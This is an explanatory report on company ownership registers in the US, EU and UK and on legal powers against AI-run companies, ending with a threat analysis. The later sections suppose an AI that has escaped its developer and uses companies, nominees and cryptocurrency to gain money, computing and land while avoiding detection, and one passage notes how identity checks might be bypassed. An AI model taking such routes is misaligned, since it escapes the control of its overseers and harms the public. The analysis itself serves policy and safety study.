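Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 in the annual defence bill, over President Trump's veto, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. FinCEN began taking beneficial-ownership reports on 1 January 2024. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, puts the number of companies covered at about 32 million. These were American companies and foreign ones registered to do business in a state. The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including banks, listed companies, and firms with an American office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in yearly sales. It therefore applied mainly to small companies, which include most shell companies.

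A company had to report everyone who owned at least 25% of it and everyone who had "substantial control", which covered senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove them, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. The company gave each person's name, date of birth and address, with an image of a passport or driving licence. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to name the "company applicant", the person who filed the formation papers. FinCEN did little to check the answers, although lying deliberately was a crime.

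The public could not see the register. Federal investigators could search it, state and local police needed a court's authorisation to do so, and a bank could look up a customer only if the customer agreed.

If these rules had still applied when Clara formed her storage company on 5 January 2026, the company would have had until 4 February to report her as its owner and applicant. After she withdrew on 1 March and left a program in charge, the company would have had 30 days to correct the entry. It could have named its treasurer, Maria, as it could at a bank. With no human staff, it would have had no truthful name to give, although FinCEN expected every company to have at least one person in substantial control. But companies did not have to update the applicant's details, so Clara's name would have stayed on file as the person who set the company up. That is probably the most useful information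 a register can hold about an ownerless company, because it gives an investigator someone to question.

### The exemption for American companies

In December 2024 and January 2025, two federal judges in Texas blocked the Act's reporting requirement nationwide. The last of their orders stopped applying on 18 February 2025. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or companies, and on 26 March it removed the reporting duty for all companies formed in the United States. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

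The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies, but only after finding that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to investigators. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. The Treasury made this finding for all American companies and gave its reasons in FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025).

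The main reason was cost. FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $22.7 billion on initial and updated reports in the first year and $5.6 billion a year after that. The first-year total averages about $700 for each of 32 million companies, but in its 2022 analysis FinCEN put the cost at about $85 for a company with a simple structure, which it expected most companies to have.

FinCEN offered much less argument about whether the reports were useful. It argued that the vast majority of small businesses belong to hard-working people who do nothing illegal. That is true, but a register can help police even when most people on it are honest, as vehicle registration does. FinCEN also admitted that it had not been able to measure the value of the reports and that its earlier estimates were partly speculative. The critics have no good measurement either, because the full register existed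 for little more than a year, with interruptions.

The Treasury conceded that the exemption could help criminals, but relied on the checks that banks carry out when a company opens an account. A bank's file helps an investigator who already knows which bank to ask, but not one who is investigating a company that keeps its money in stablecoins or trying to find every company that names the same person. In February 2026 FinCEN let banks carry out these account-opening checks less often.

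The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final rule on 11 August, and it took effect three days later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "a victory for common sense and American small businesses" and said it would not compromise national security. The final rule goes slightly further than the interim one, since foreign companies no longer have to name an American who filed their registration papers.

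FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about American companies and individuals. Bisanz and colleagues explain that it plans to do this only once and will keep anything in filings made after 10 February 2027. Because the deletion covers information linked to American companies as well as to American people, it would apparently also remove a foreigner's entry as the owner of a Delaware LLC.

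The federal register therefore has no entry for Clara's company, which she formed in 2026, and no official would notice when the company stopped having an owner.

### The states' lawsuit

The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemption. They argue that it frees 99.9% of businesses from the Act (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule*, 2026). This is consistent with the number of foreign companies that still have to report, which is about 20,000, or 0.06% of 32 million. Delaware and Nevada joined the lawsuit, although both earn money from registering companies and neither asks its own companies for their beneficial owners.

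Weissinger and McClanahan (2026), in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, had predicted that a challenge would focus on whether the Treasury may use its exemption power to remove the main group that Congress wanted to cover. They add that, under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. The states' best argument seems to be that the Treasury exceeded its exemption power, since Congress would hardly have written 23 careful exemptions if it expected one official to exempt every American company. The Treasury can answer that the Act lets it exempt "any" class of entities and sets no limit on the size of the class.

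The states also argue that FinCEN did not properly consult the two other departments and that it announced the deletion without inviting comments. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that they have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case proceeds, and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting the data. The deletion may matter more than the exemption. A court or a later administration could restore the duty to report, but FinCEN would then have to ask millions of companies again for information it had deleted, and some of those companies would no longer exist.

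The rule also has opponents besides the suing states. CPA Practice Advisor's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* quotes Frank Russo, an adviser at the Conservative Political Action Conference, who thinks that the underlying law is still valuable and that the Treasury's rule cripples public safety officers. Nelson Bunn, who represents prosecutors, said it would be harder to tell bad actors from legitimate businesses when investigating American shell companies that cartels and scammers use.

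Other states opposed the whole Act. In *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*, the West Virginia Attorney General's Office announced that 26 states were backing a challenge to it, citing 150 million hours of work and nearly $30 billion in costs over two years, which is in line with FinCEN's own estimates. Attorney General JB McCuskey also called the Act a holdover of Biden-era efforts, but Congress passed it 19 days before Joe Biden took office.

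### What foreign companies and a few states still report

A company formed abroad must still report if it registers to do business in an American state. It has 30 days to give an American address, which may be its registered agent's, and to name any beneficial owners who are not Americans. If all its beneficial owners are Americans, it files a report that names no owners, according to Morrison Foerster.

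FinCEN kept this duty because it considers foreign companies a greater risk to national security, and because Americans do not bear the burden. As evidence of the greater risk, it cited the FATF–Egmont study, in which most of the cases with shell companies included a company from a foreign jurisdiction. The study is weak support for treating American companies differently, because governments around the world supplied the cases, and a Delaware LLC is a foreign company in a Kenyan or French case.

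The duty also depends on where the company was formed, not on where the owner lives. If Anna, who lives in Vienna, registers her Cayman Islands company in Florida, it must report her, but if she forms a Florida LLC instead, nobody has to report anything. A person or program can therefore avoid the register by using an American company. A Cayman LLC run by software would reveal little more if its only human officer were Maria and she were American, because its report would not name any owners.

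States could fill the gap, but few have tried. New York passed its own LLC Transparency Act in 2023, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a reporting company by reference to the federal rules, so when the Treasury exempted American companies, New York's law was also limited to LLCs formed outside the United States. The legislature passed a bill to break this link, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The District of Columbia has its own definition, and since 2020 it has asked companies that register there to name anyone who owns more than 10% and anyone who controls their financial or operating decisions.

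Another FinCEN rule would have required the professionals who close home sales to report the people behind any company or trust that bought a home without a mortgage. It would have covered the house bought by the LLC of Bayern's imaginary robot, if the LLC had paid in cash. Vetri and Stapp (2026) report in *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule* that a federal court in Texas set the rule aside on 19 March 2026.

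### The European registers and the ruling of 2022

In May 2015 the EU required each member state to set up a register of the beneficial owners of companies, trusts, foundations and similar entities. Police, other authorities, banks, notaries and lawyers could use the registers. Members of the public had to show a "legitimate interest", which the EU did not define, so countries interpreted it very differently. A 2018 amendment required countries to open their company registers to everyone by January 2020. A year after that deadline, Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, found that nine countries still had no public register.

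Open registers have produced results. In 2018 campaigners used Slovakia's register to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Transparency International EU also points to Luxembourg, where in 2020, the year after the public register opened, more companies were deregistered than registered for the first time in the country's history. That suggests some owners preferred closing a company to having their names published. They could also have moved to a country with weaker disclosure rules, and the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year for company formation.

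The open period ended in November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the 2018 provision in two cases from Luxembourg. In one of them, an owner argued that publication exposed him to kidnapping. The court ruled that letting any member of the public see the data interfered with the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data, because an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances. It did not think the fight against money laundering required that, but it accepted that journalists and civil society organisations have a legitimate interest in the registers.

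Transparency International EU thinks the fear behind the ruling is overstated. A register doesn't show what an owner is worth or what the company holds, and owners can usually give a business address. The organisation also argues that there is no evidence that disclosure has caused harm. This answers the kidnapping argument fairly well, but it doesn't fully address the court's reasoning, which depended on whether everyone needed access and did not require proof of harm.

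At least eight countries closed their registers to the public, including journalists, straight after the ruling. Fourteen formally kept theirs open, but according to Transparency International EU's December 2026 policy brief, reporters and campaigners often had to identify themselves, pay a fee or download entries one at a time. Most of these hurdles existed before the ruling. They are a nuisance to someone checking one company, but they make it almost impossible to search for patterns, such as one person who appears as the owner of 300 companies. A paid nominee like Boris would be easiest to spot in that kind of search.

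A 2024 EU directive tries to restore some of the lost access. According to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, it presumes that journalists, civil society organisations and academics whose work is connected with money laundering have a legitimate interest, so they should get general access without having to justify each request. Member states had until July 2026 to implement this. Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025) reported that Transparency International tested the existing systems in those countries and that Ireland rejected its request.

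CIJ Europe's *EU Asset Transparency Gaps Persist as Dirty Money Risks Grow* reported in September 2025 that authorities in several EU countries also lacked full access to ownership registers, either because of national law or because the systems could not exchange data. This is the more serious problem for tracing a chain of companies across borders. But journalists can still be useful in investigating an AI-run company, since the police would have no reason to look into one that pays its taxes and serves its customers.

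### What changes in July 2027

Under the directives, companies look for their beneficial owners much as European banks do. If a company has none, its senior managers go on the register, and several countries treat them as if they were the beneficial owners. German lawyers call such an entry a "fictitious beneficial owner". Anyone who looked up a German company controlled by a program would therefore probably find its human director's name and might take that person for the owner.

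Under the EU regulation that applies from 10 July 2027, a company that cannot identify a beneficial owner will have to file a statement that it has none or could not determine who its beneficial owners are, and justify it. It will also have to list its senior managers as managers rather than as beneficial owners. The regulation extends reporting duties to some companies from outside the EU, such as those that buy land there. If Clara's LLC bought a warehouse in Rotterdam, it would have to report to the Dutch register regardless of American law.

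If a company with no human owner truthfully said so, its statement would be the first thing on any of these registers to distinguish it from an ordinary company. The statement would be far from conclusive, because widely held companies will file it as well, but officials could check the justifications for unusual ones.

The 2024 directive also requires registers to verify entries when they receive them and at intervals afterwards, and allows them to inspect a company's premises. Banks already have to tell the register when its entry does not match what they know about a customer. Boffa (2026), in *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports*, reports that the EU's new format will not apply to old entries immediately, so registers may be lenient about mismatches in them.

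### Britain's public register

Since 2016, the UK's company registrar, Companies House, has published the beneficial owners of UK companies free of charge. British law calls them people with significant control. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) describes them as people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions "even without formal ownership". This can include a retired founder who still approves major decisions.

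For years Companies House did not check the entries and had to accept any form that was filled in properly. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness counted more than 4,000 beneficial owners listed on the register as under two years old. The businessman Kevin Brewer had registered a company with Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for Companies House, as a director without Cable's knowledge. Brewer said he wanted to show how easy it was. In 2018 he became the first person in Britain convicted of filing false company information.

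Parliament responded with the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Companies House can now question a filing, reject it or remove false information from the register. Since 18 November 2025 it has also required directors and people with significant control to prove their identity.

A person can verify their identity online with photo identification and a current address, or through an authorised agent such as an accountant. *Verify your identity for Companies House*, the government's instructions, lists the accepted documents, including a biometric passport from any country and a British driving licence. Nobody can form a company until its directors have verified their identities, and new owners must do so within 14 days. These checks are considerably stricter than the photocopy that an American bank may accept from an absent owner. An AI system would find them hard to pass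 alone because the usual route with a passport involves reading the document's chip and scanning a live face. Agents may be an easier route, since many offered companies to invented customers in Findley and colleagues' experiments.

### The first year of identity checks

*Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reported after a year that about 90% of live companies had complied and that Companies House had verified people in more than 12 million appointments. An appointment is one person's role in one company, so the number of people is smaller. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reported that on 11 November 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. The remaining 0.5% would be more than 25,000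 companies on a register of over five million.

The 88% compliance rate is encouraging but shows less than it seems to. The infants and invented directors cannot verify themselves, so the false entries should be concentrated among the companies that have not complied. Companies House expects every company to have complied, or to be on a path to compliance or enforcement, by the end of March 2027. The number of remaining companies that disappear will be better evidence of the old register's accuracy than the compliance rate.

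The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, equivalent to about 0.6% of the 12 million appointments, and Companies House found 14,000 wrong addresses for people with significant control. The 0.6% does not measure the register's error rate, because correcting a date of birth does not show whether the person really owns the company.

Early enforcement has been light. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes the first prosecutions, in which a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs, on 16 September 2026. Two had continued to act as directors without verifying their identities, though both verified them before the hearing. The third, who received the largest fine, had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue as a director. These cases involved late paperwork,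 and there is not yet any evidence of how the system treats someone who resists it. Companies House also mentions disqualifying directors and plans to mark unverified people on the public register.

Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* (2026) reported in March that Companies House had postponed one part of the reform, checks on the people who file documents on companies' behalf, until at least November 2026. The delay matters for an AI-run company because a program could easily file documents in a verified director's name.

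### What the British registers would reveal

Suppose Clara's memberless LLC is valid and forms a British company to run a warehouse in Leeds, with Boris as the company's director. Boris verifies his identity with his own passport. The company has to report its people with significant control. Another company can appear on the register in place of a human only if it discloses its own owners in a similar way, and Clara's LLC does not. The British company therefore has to look for a human with a majority stake in the LLC. There is none, so it can file a standard statement that it has no registrable person.

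Anyone could then see online that an American LLC owns the company, that Boris is its director, and that it reports no controlling owner. All of this would be true, and it is more than any American register would show. But hundreds of thousands of British companies also report no controlling owner, most of them because no shareholder holds more than 25%.

If the LLC bought the warehouse directly, it would have to join a separate register of foreign organisations that own British land, which opened in August 2022. The LLC could not become the registered owner of the land without an entry, which a regulated British professional must verify. A foreign organisation with no identifiable beneficial owner must name its managing officers. The rule covers purchases, and leases of more than seven years, so the LLC could rent the warehouse for five years without registering.

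This land register also has gaps. Arun Advani, Andy Summers and colleagues, economists and lawyers at British universities, estimated in 2023 that the public could not learn the beneficial owner of about 70% of the properties held by foreign shell companies. They blamed the register's design more than lawbreaking. For example, the register withheld information about trusts.

### Where the registers fail

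| | United States in 2024 | United States now | European Union from July 2027 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | About 32 million American and foreign companies | About 20,000 foreign companies | Companies in each member state and some from outside | British companies, and foreign owners of British land |
| Ownership threshold | 25% or more | 25% or more, non-Americans only | 25% or more | More than 25% |
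| What officials check | Very little | Very little | Entries, on arrival and at intervals | Identity of directors and owners |
| Who may look | Investigators, and banks with the customer's consent | The same | Authorities, banks, and people with a legitimate interest | Anyone |
| Entry for a company that no human owns or controls | None that was truthful | None, if it is American | A statement that it has no owner, plus its managers | A statement that it has no registrable person, plus a verified director |

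The difference between "25% or more" and "more than 25%" affects a common case. If four friends each own a quarter of a company, the American rule and the new EU rule count all four as beneficial owners, but in Britain none of them qualifies through shares alone.

The exemption has also made the European registers less useful, because a chain of companies can be traced only as far as its first undisclosed owner. Luxembourg's register may correctly list a Wyoming LLC as a company's owner, but an official who then inquires in Wyoming will find only a registered agent's address. Before 2025, a federal agency could at least look up the LLC's entry for a foreign government.

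Laws with the same main features can also work very differently in practice, according to unfinished research on six European countries described in Open Ownership's *Research Symposium Synthesis Report*. Some of the best evidence that registers can change behaviour comes from Chile, where officials built ownership data into the system for awarding public contracts. Open Ownership's *Effective access to beneficial ownership information* reports that the number of conflicts of interest detected each month fell by 69% between December 2022 and February 2025. Bidders may have stopped entering such contests or learned to hide the connection better, and the figure doesn't show which. Still, Chile checked the ownership data against the officials awarding the contracts. Without any such check, a register depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in.

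Verifying a register's entries would not reveal an AI system that acts through a human owner. Suppose that Boris holds all the shares in a British company and runs it for an AI system that has escaped its developer. If no other person has a claim to the company, the entry naming Boris as its owner is correct, so Companies House has nothing to change and prosecutors cannot charge him with making a false filing.

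The registers would have to require companies to report whether software makes their decisions, but none currently does. Delaware's draft law would put that fact on the public record, but only for companies that choose to register as artificial intelligence companies. If reporting were compulsory, Boris could still lie, but he would commit an offence by failing to report.

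## What governments can do to an AI-run company, and how much one would help a hostile AI

Suppose an official learns that a program runs Clara's storage company and that no human owns it. In most places this alone would give the government no legal grounds to act, because few laws require a human to control a company. The official would need to find something else, such as a crime, an unpaid fee or a false answer to a bank. Governments then have several powers, which differ mainly in what an official must find before using them.

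### Closing the company

A registrar can dissolve a company without going to court. Under the uniform LLC act, the state office may do so if the company fails to pay its fees, file its annual report or keep a registered agent. The office must first send a notice, for which it needs only an address, and allow time to fix the problem. But a program can easily pay a small fee on time, so this power mostly dissolves companies that nobody is running any more.

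Courts can close companies for misconduct. Delaware's Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's registration for abusing its legal powers, and a British minister can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest. The uniform act lets a member ask a court to dissolve a company whose business is unlawful, but a memberless company has no member to ask, so officials would need another legal basis. Delaware's draft law on artificial intelligence companies would let the Secretary of State order a dissolution directly.

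In Britain, whatever a dissolved company still owns passes to the Crown. An American LLC with no members would first have to pay its creditors, and the rest would probably go to the state as unclaimed property. Dissolution would not stop the program that ran the company, which could carry on elsewhere. LoPucki imagines copies of one algorithm controlling companies in three jurisdictions. If one court revokes the first company's charter and another seizes the second company's assets, the third can keep trading and multiply again.

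LoPucki adds that this works less well for a human, because a court has grounds to disregard the separation between the three companies if one person controls them all. It is not obvious why identical copies of one program would fare better. A court might treat the companies as one business if there were proof that the same software ran all three, though this would be hard to prove if the copies ran on servers in different countries.

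### Freezing and taking its property

A freezing order stops property from moving while a case goes on, and it works through whoever holds the property. A judge can order a bank to block an account without knowing who owns it, and the bank obeys because the judge can punish it. In 2019 an English judge ordered unknown hackers and the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex not to move 96 bitcoins from a ransom that an insurer had paid. The order would have achieved much less if the coins had been in a wallet that only the hackers controlled, because the hackers could ignore it more easily than the exchange could.

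Forfeiture takes property permanently. Criminal forfeiture requires a conviction, and convicting an American company normally means proving that an employee or other agent committed the crime. That could be impossible if a program made every decision. American prosecutors can avoid the problem through civil forfeiture, in which they sue the property itself and must show that it is more likely than not connected to a crime. Anyone who wants the property back must come forward to claim it.

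This procedure works unusually well against a company with no human behind it. If prosecutors seized $200,000 from Clara's company, the company could contest the seizure only if a human signed its claim under penalty of perjury and a lawyer appeared for it in court. The government could then question the company about its identity and its connection to the money. The company would therefore have to expose itself to have any chance of getting the money back.

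Property abroad is harder to take because the government usually has to ask a foreign court or police force for help. But if a foreign bank holds the money and also keeps an account at an American bank, American law lets prosecutors take an equal sum from the American account. To seize cryptocurrency in a private wallet, the government needs the wallet's secret key. In 2021 the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to hackers, because it had obtained the key to the wallet.

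### The people who set it up

The government could also pursue Clara. LoPucki thinks people might launch companies run by algorithms partly to avoid this. If Clara told her program only to maximise profit, and the program later hired a burglar to steal a competitor's servers, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended the burglary. He suggests they could then charge her only with launching the program recklessly, a lesser offence. Victims could still sue her for carelessness, but they would have to find her first, which could be hard because the registrar may never have asked for her name.

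Two cases involving cryptocurrency software show how these powers work when the defendant has taken trouble to have nobody in charge.

### Ooki DAO

In 2019, bZeroX LLC launched a program that let anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it handed control to the Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation whose token holders voted on how to run the program. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading, alleged that the founders expected this to put the program beyond the reach of American law.

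The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. According to the law firm Proskauer, the regulator could find no physical address or publicly identifiable person to serve. It instead put the papers into the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022) reported that Judge William Orrick accepted this method of service in October. He confirmed his decision in December after considering objections from four cryptocurrency groups.

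The DAO never answered the lawsuit, and Judge Orrick ruled against it by default on 8 June 2023 in the Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). The commodities statute applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations, and he held that the CFTC had sufficiently alleged that the DAO was an unincorporated association. The court had jurisdiction because token holders had voted, and the founders had acted for the DAO, from inside the United States. Orrick fined the DAO $214,514 for each of three violations, or $643,542 in total, and banned it from further violations.

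Orrick could not easily stop the program, because it runs on the Ethereum blockchain, which no single firm controls. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* notes that his order required web hosts and domain registrars to take down the DAO's website, but did not require anyone to shut down the program. Orrick wrote that removing the website might be the only way to give his ban any effect.

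The founders were easier to reach. According to Blockworks, they paid $250,000 to settle with the CFTC when it sued the DAO. By leaving the LLC behind, token holders also lost its protection from personal liability. In March 2023, in a separate lawsuit, a California judge let users who had lost money in a hack argue that the DAO was a general partnership, which would make its partners personally liable for its debts.

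The Ooki ruling is a limited precedent because the judge had to assume that the CFTC's factual claims were true and no defendant disputed them. The ruling also depended on there being human token holders, since a program alone is not an association. If Clara's LLC is valid, a regulator would not have to repeat the first three months of the Ooki case, because the LLC is already a legal person with a registered agent.

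### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides who is paying whom. A user deposits, say, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) into a pool, receives a password, and uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, an observer who sees one withdrawal has no obvious way to tell whose money it is. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their control of the pools in an online ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to change or delete them.

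The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, barring Americans from dealing with it. According to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, the government accused it of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million that the North Korean hacking group Lazarus had stolen. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them.

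The opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) depends on the meaning of "property." The sanctions statute lets the President block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must have some control over a thing and normally can keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using the pools, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

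The Treasury's regulations count contracts and services "of any nature" as property, and the government argued that the pools were both. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that software nobody controls cannot supply the second. He also said the pools were tools for providing a service rather than services themselves. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it.

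Willett conceded that leaving such technology outside the sanctions law had real downsides, but said Congress would have to fix this. The Treasury did not appeal. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) reports that the Treasury chose to lift the sanctions as a matter of discretion, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" in the case. It removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025 and told the trial court that there was nothing left to decide (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, 2025). The judge disagreed, and in April he declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

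Governments have had more success against Tornado Cash's developers than against its software. When OFAC (2025) removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, it kept the property of one developer, Roman Semenov, blocked. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced another, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a third, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

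The ruling would do little to protect an AI-run company from sanctions. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the court's reasoning would not seem to cover organisations that keep some control over their software. A company run by a general-purpose AI model is different again, because the software can adapt without human direction. But the company's servers, bank balance and warehouse can all be owned, so OFAC could block them if the other conditions for sanctions were met. The requirement of a foreign interest would be a bigger obstacle for OFAC if the company were American and had no foreign backers or customers.

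### Software that belongs to nobody

If an AI system escaped its developer and had no company, the question would be who owns the system itself. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that ordinary property law can supply an owner. If the software runs on a server that one person uses exclusively, that person should own it. If it runs on a large cloud provider's machines and nobody can trace its owner, it should belong to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes custody of it, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Governments or charities could pay bounties for capturing software that is harmful or otherwise not worth capturing.

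Fagan worries mainly about tax. He imagines an automated tax-filing service whose owner has become untraceable. The service pays no tax, undercuts competitors that do, and gradually drives them out. His rule would give the service an owner the government could tax. The rule is less reassuring for safety, because the winner of a bounty would then control a system that its developer had failed to contain, and other copies might remain at large.

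A company could also protect an AI from the bounty hunters in his proposal, an advantage that the debate tends to miss. In Bayern's technique, the founder transfers the software and its machines to the LLC. The software then has a legal owner, so a bounty hunter who took it would be stealing unless a judge had first found the company invalid.

### LoPucki's case for alarm

A program that encrypts people's files and collects a ransom in bitcoin does not need a company to do so, but LoPucki argues that without a legal identity it could not spend the proceeds in the legitimate economy, even to order goods online and have them delivered. It could pretend to be a human, but that requires fraud, the deception might be discovered at any time, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person. A company, by contrast, can send a different employee to every meeting without arousing suspicion.

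A legal identity would let an AI build wealth, since a company can borrow, invest and trade in the legitimate economy. LoPucki notes that American companies may spend money on political campaigns too. The company would also conceal the AI, because customers would see nothing unusual about dealing with an LLC.

Bayern sees little added danger, because an AI system can already do most of this through one willing human, who has legal personality. LoPucki gives three answers. First, a program might do anything, including things almost any human would refuse to do. Second, police can threaten a human with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure. Third, a program can copy itself in moments, but a human who wants more accomplices has to find, motivate and trust each one.

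He is right that a human in charge can be frightened, but a program that owns property through a company would still depend on people. It would need someone like Maria, the treasurer, to satisfy a bank, and others to answer lawsuits and unlock the warehouse. Any of them could refuse an order or go to the police. The company's real advantage over a nominee is protection from theft. Boris, as sole shareholder, could keep everything, whereas Maria would be embezzling from her employer if she took its money.

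LoPucki also predicted in 2018 that once the hardware and software existed, people would certainly launch such companies, whether for terrorism, profit, philanthropy, curiosity or to avoid liability. He estimated then that a computer able to run a copy of IBM's Watson might cost $500,000 to $1 million. Anyone can now rent a far more capable model for a small monthly fee, but no such company is known to exist. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because one could easily go unnoticed. A possible explanation for the lack of known examples is that a person with a profitable program usually wants to keep the profits.

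### Whether registration makes an AI easier to stop

A company also leaves records and owns things that a court can seize, as the backers of Delaware's draft law point out. The cryptocurrency cases partly support their argument. The CFTC had to argue that it could serve legal papers on the Ooki DAO through a website chat box, because the DAO had no registered agent, and OFAC could not sanction the Tornado Cash pools because nobody owned them. An ordinary LLC would have had neither defence, since it has a registered agent and owns its assets.

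Registration helps only after someone has a reason to look, and American registers would not show that software was in charge. The people most likely to notice are those who deal with the company, such as its bank, landlord and staff. A company's usefulness to a hostile AI therefore depends on what the AI wants to acquire.

| Asset | What an AI could do without a company | What a company adds | What exposure it brings |
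|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Hold cryptocurrency in a wallet | A bank account, loans, the right to sue for debts | Identity checks, reports of suspicious payments, accounts that a court can freeze |
| Rented computing | Pay with cryptocurrency, use a human's account or steal access | Large, long contracts that a court will enforce | A supplier with usage records that can cut off service |
| Land | Occupy it only through a human who holds the title or lease | Ownership or a lease in the company's own name | A fixed address, often a public record, and property that cannot leave the country |
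| Staff | Pay freelancers online, perhaps under a false name | Formal jobs, payroll and credibility | Tax filings, and employees who can testify or walk out |

A company helps an AI least with holding money, if the AI is willing to keep it in cryptocurrency. It helps more with renting computing power, but only if the AI wants more than it can buy or steal in small amounts. It helps most with owning land, which is also the easiest asset for a government to take. A hostile AI that planned to act within a few weeks would gain little from forming a company, but one that planned to build its own data centre over several years might find it hard to avoid forming one.

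No one has documented a hostile AI trying to acquire a company, so any ranking of companies, wallets and human accomplices as tools for such a system is conjecture. Some parts of the comparison do have evidence behind them. Formation agents have offered companies to invented customers, AI systems have done well in tests of obtaining computing power, and hackers have collected ransoms without registering anything. Most of the corrupt officials in StAR's sample used companies or similar entities, so human criminals with large sums to hide evidently think companies are worth the exposure. But many of those officials wanted houses and yachts in the legitimate economy, and an AI system might not.

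### Property rights as a safety measure

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that letting AI systems own property could make humans safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring certain claims when someone wrongs them. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they compare these rights with those that companies and countries already have.

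Their argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI system with goals of its own currently has nothing that the law protects, and humans may switch it off, so it has little to lose by fighting. Humans who understand this have a reason to strike first.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, and war is worth 1 to each if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A side that attacks gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1.

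Property and contract rights would let the two sides trade, which would make peace more valuable. If trade adds 3 for each side, peace is worth 6 to each, more than the 5 from a successful surprise attack. Each side then prefers peace if it expects peace from the other. If it expects an attack, attacking first is still better, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Rights would make peace possible but not guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein likewise say in their working paper that these rights are "not a panacea". They identify ways catastrophic conflict could still occur, and also consider imposing duties directly on AI systems.

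The sceptics' best objection is that the numbers could become less favourable. If an AI system became strong enough to take everything, a surprise attack might be worth 20 instead of 5, and trade would have to add more than 17 to prevent it. By then, human labour might be worth very little to the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, argued in 2024 that gains from trade do not protect the weaker party, just as they did not keep horses from being sent to the glue factory.

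A slower danger is that AI systems could grow rich lawfully until humans no longer controlled much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues, who include Salib and Goldstein, list an "AI oligarchy" and the gradual disempowerment of humans among the objections to their own proposal for AI-run companies. Wealth might also make a later attack more likely to succeed, so the rights that give AI systems a reason to keep the peace could increase what they expect to gain by attacking.

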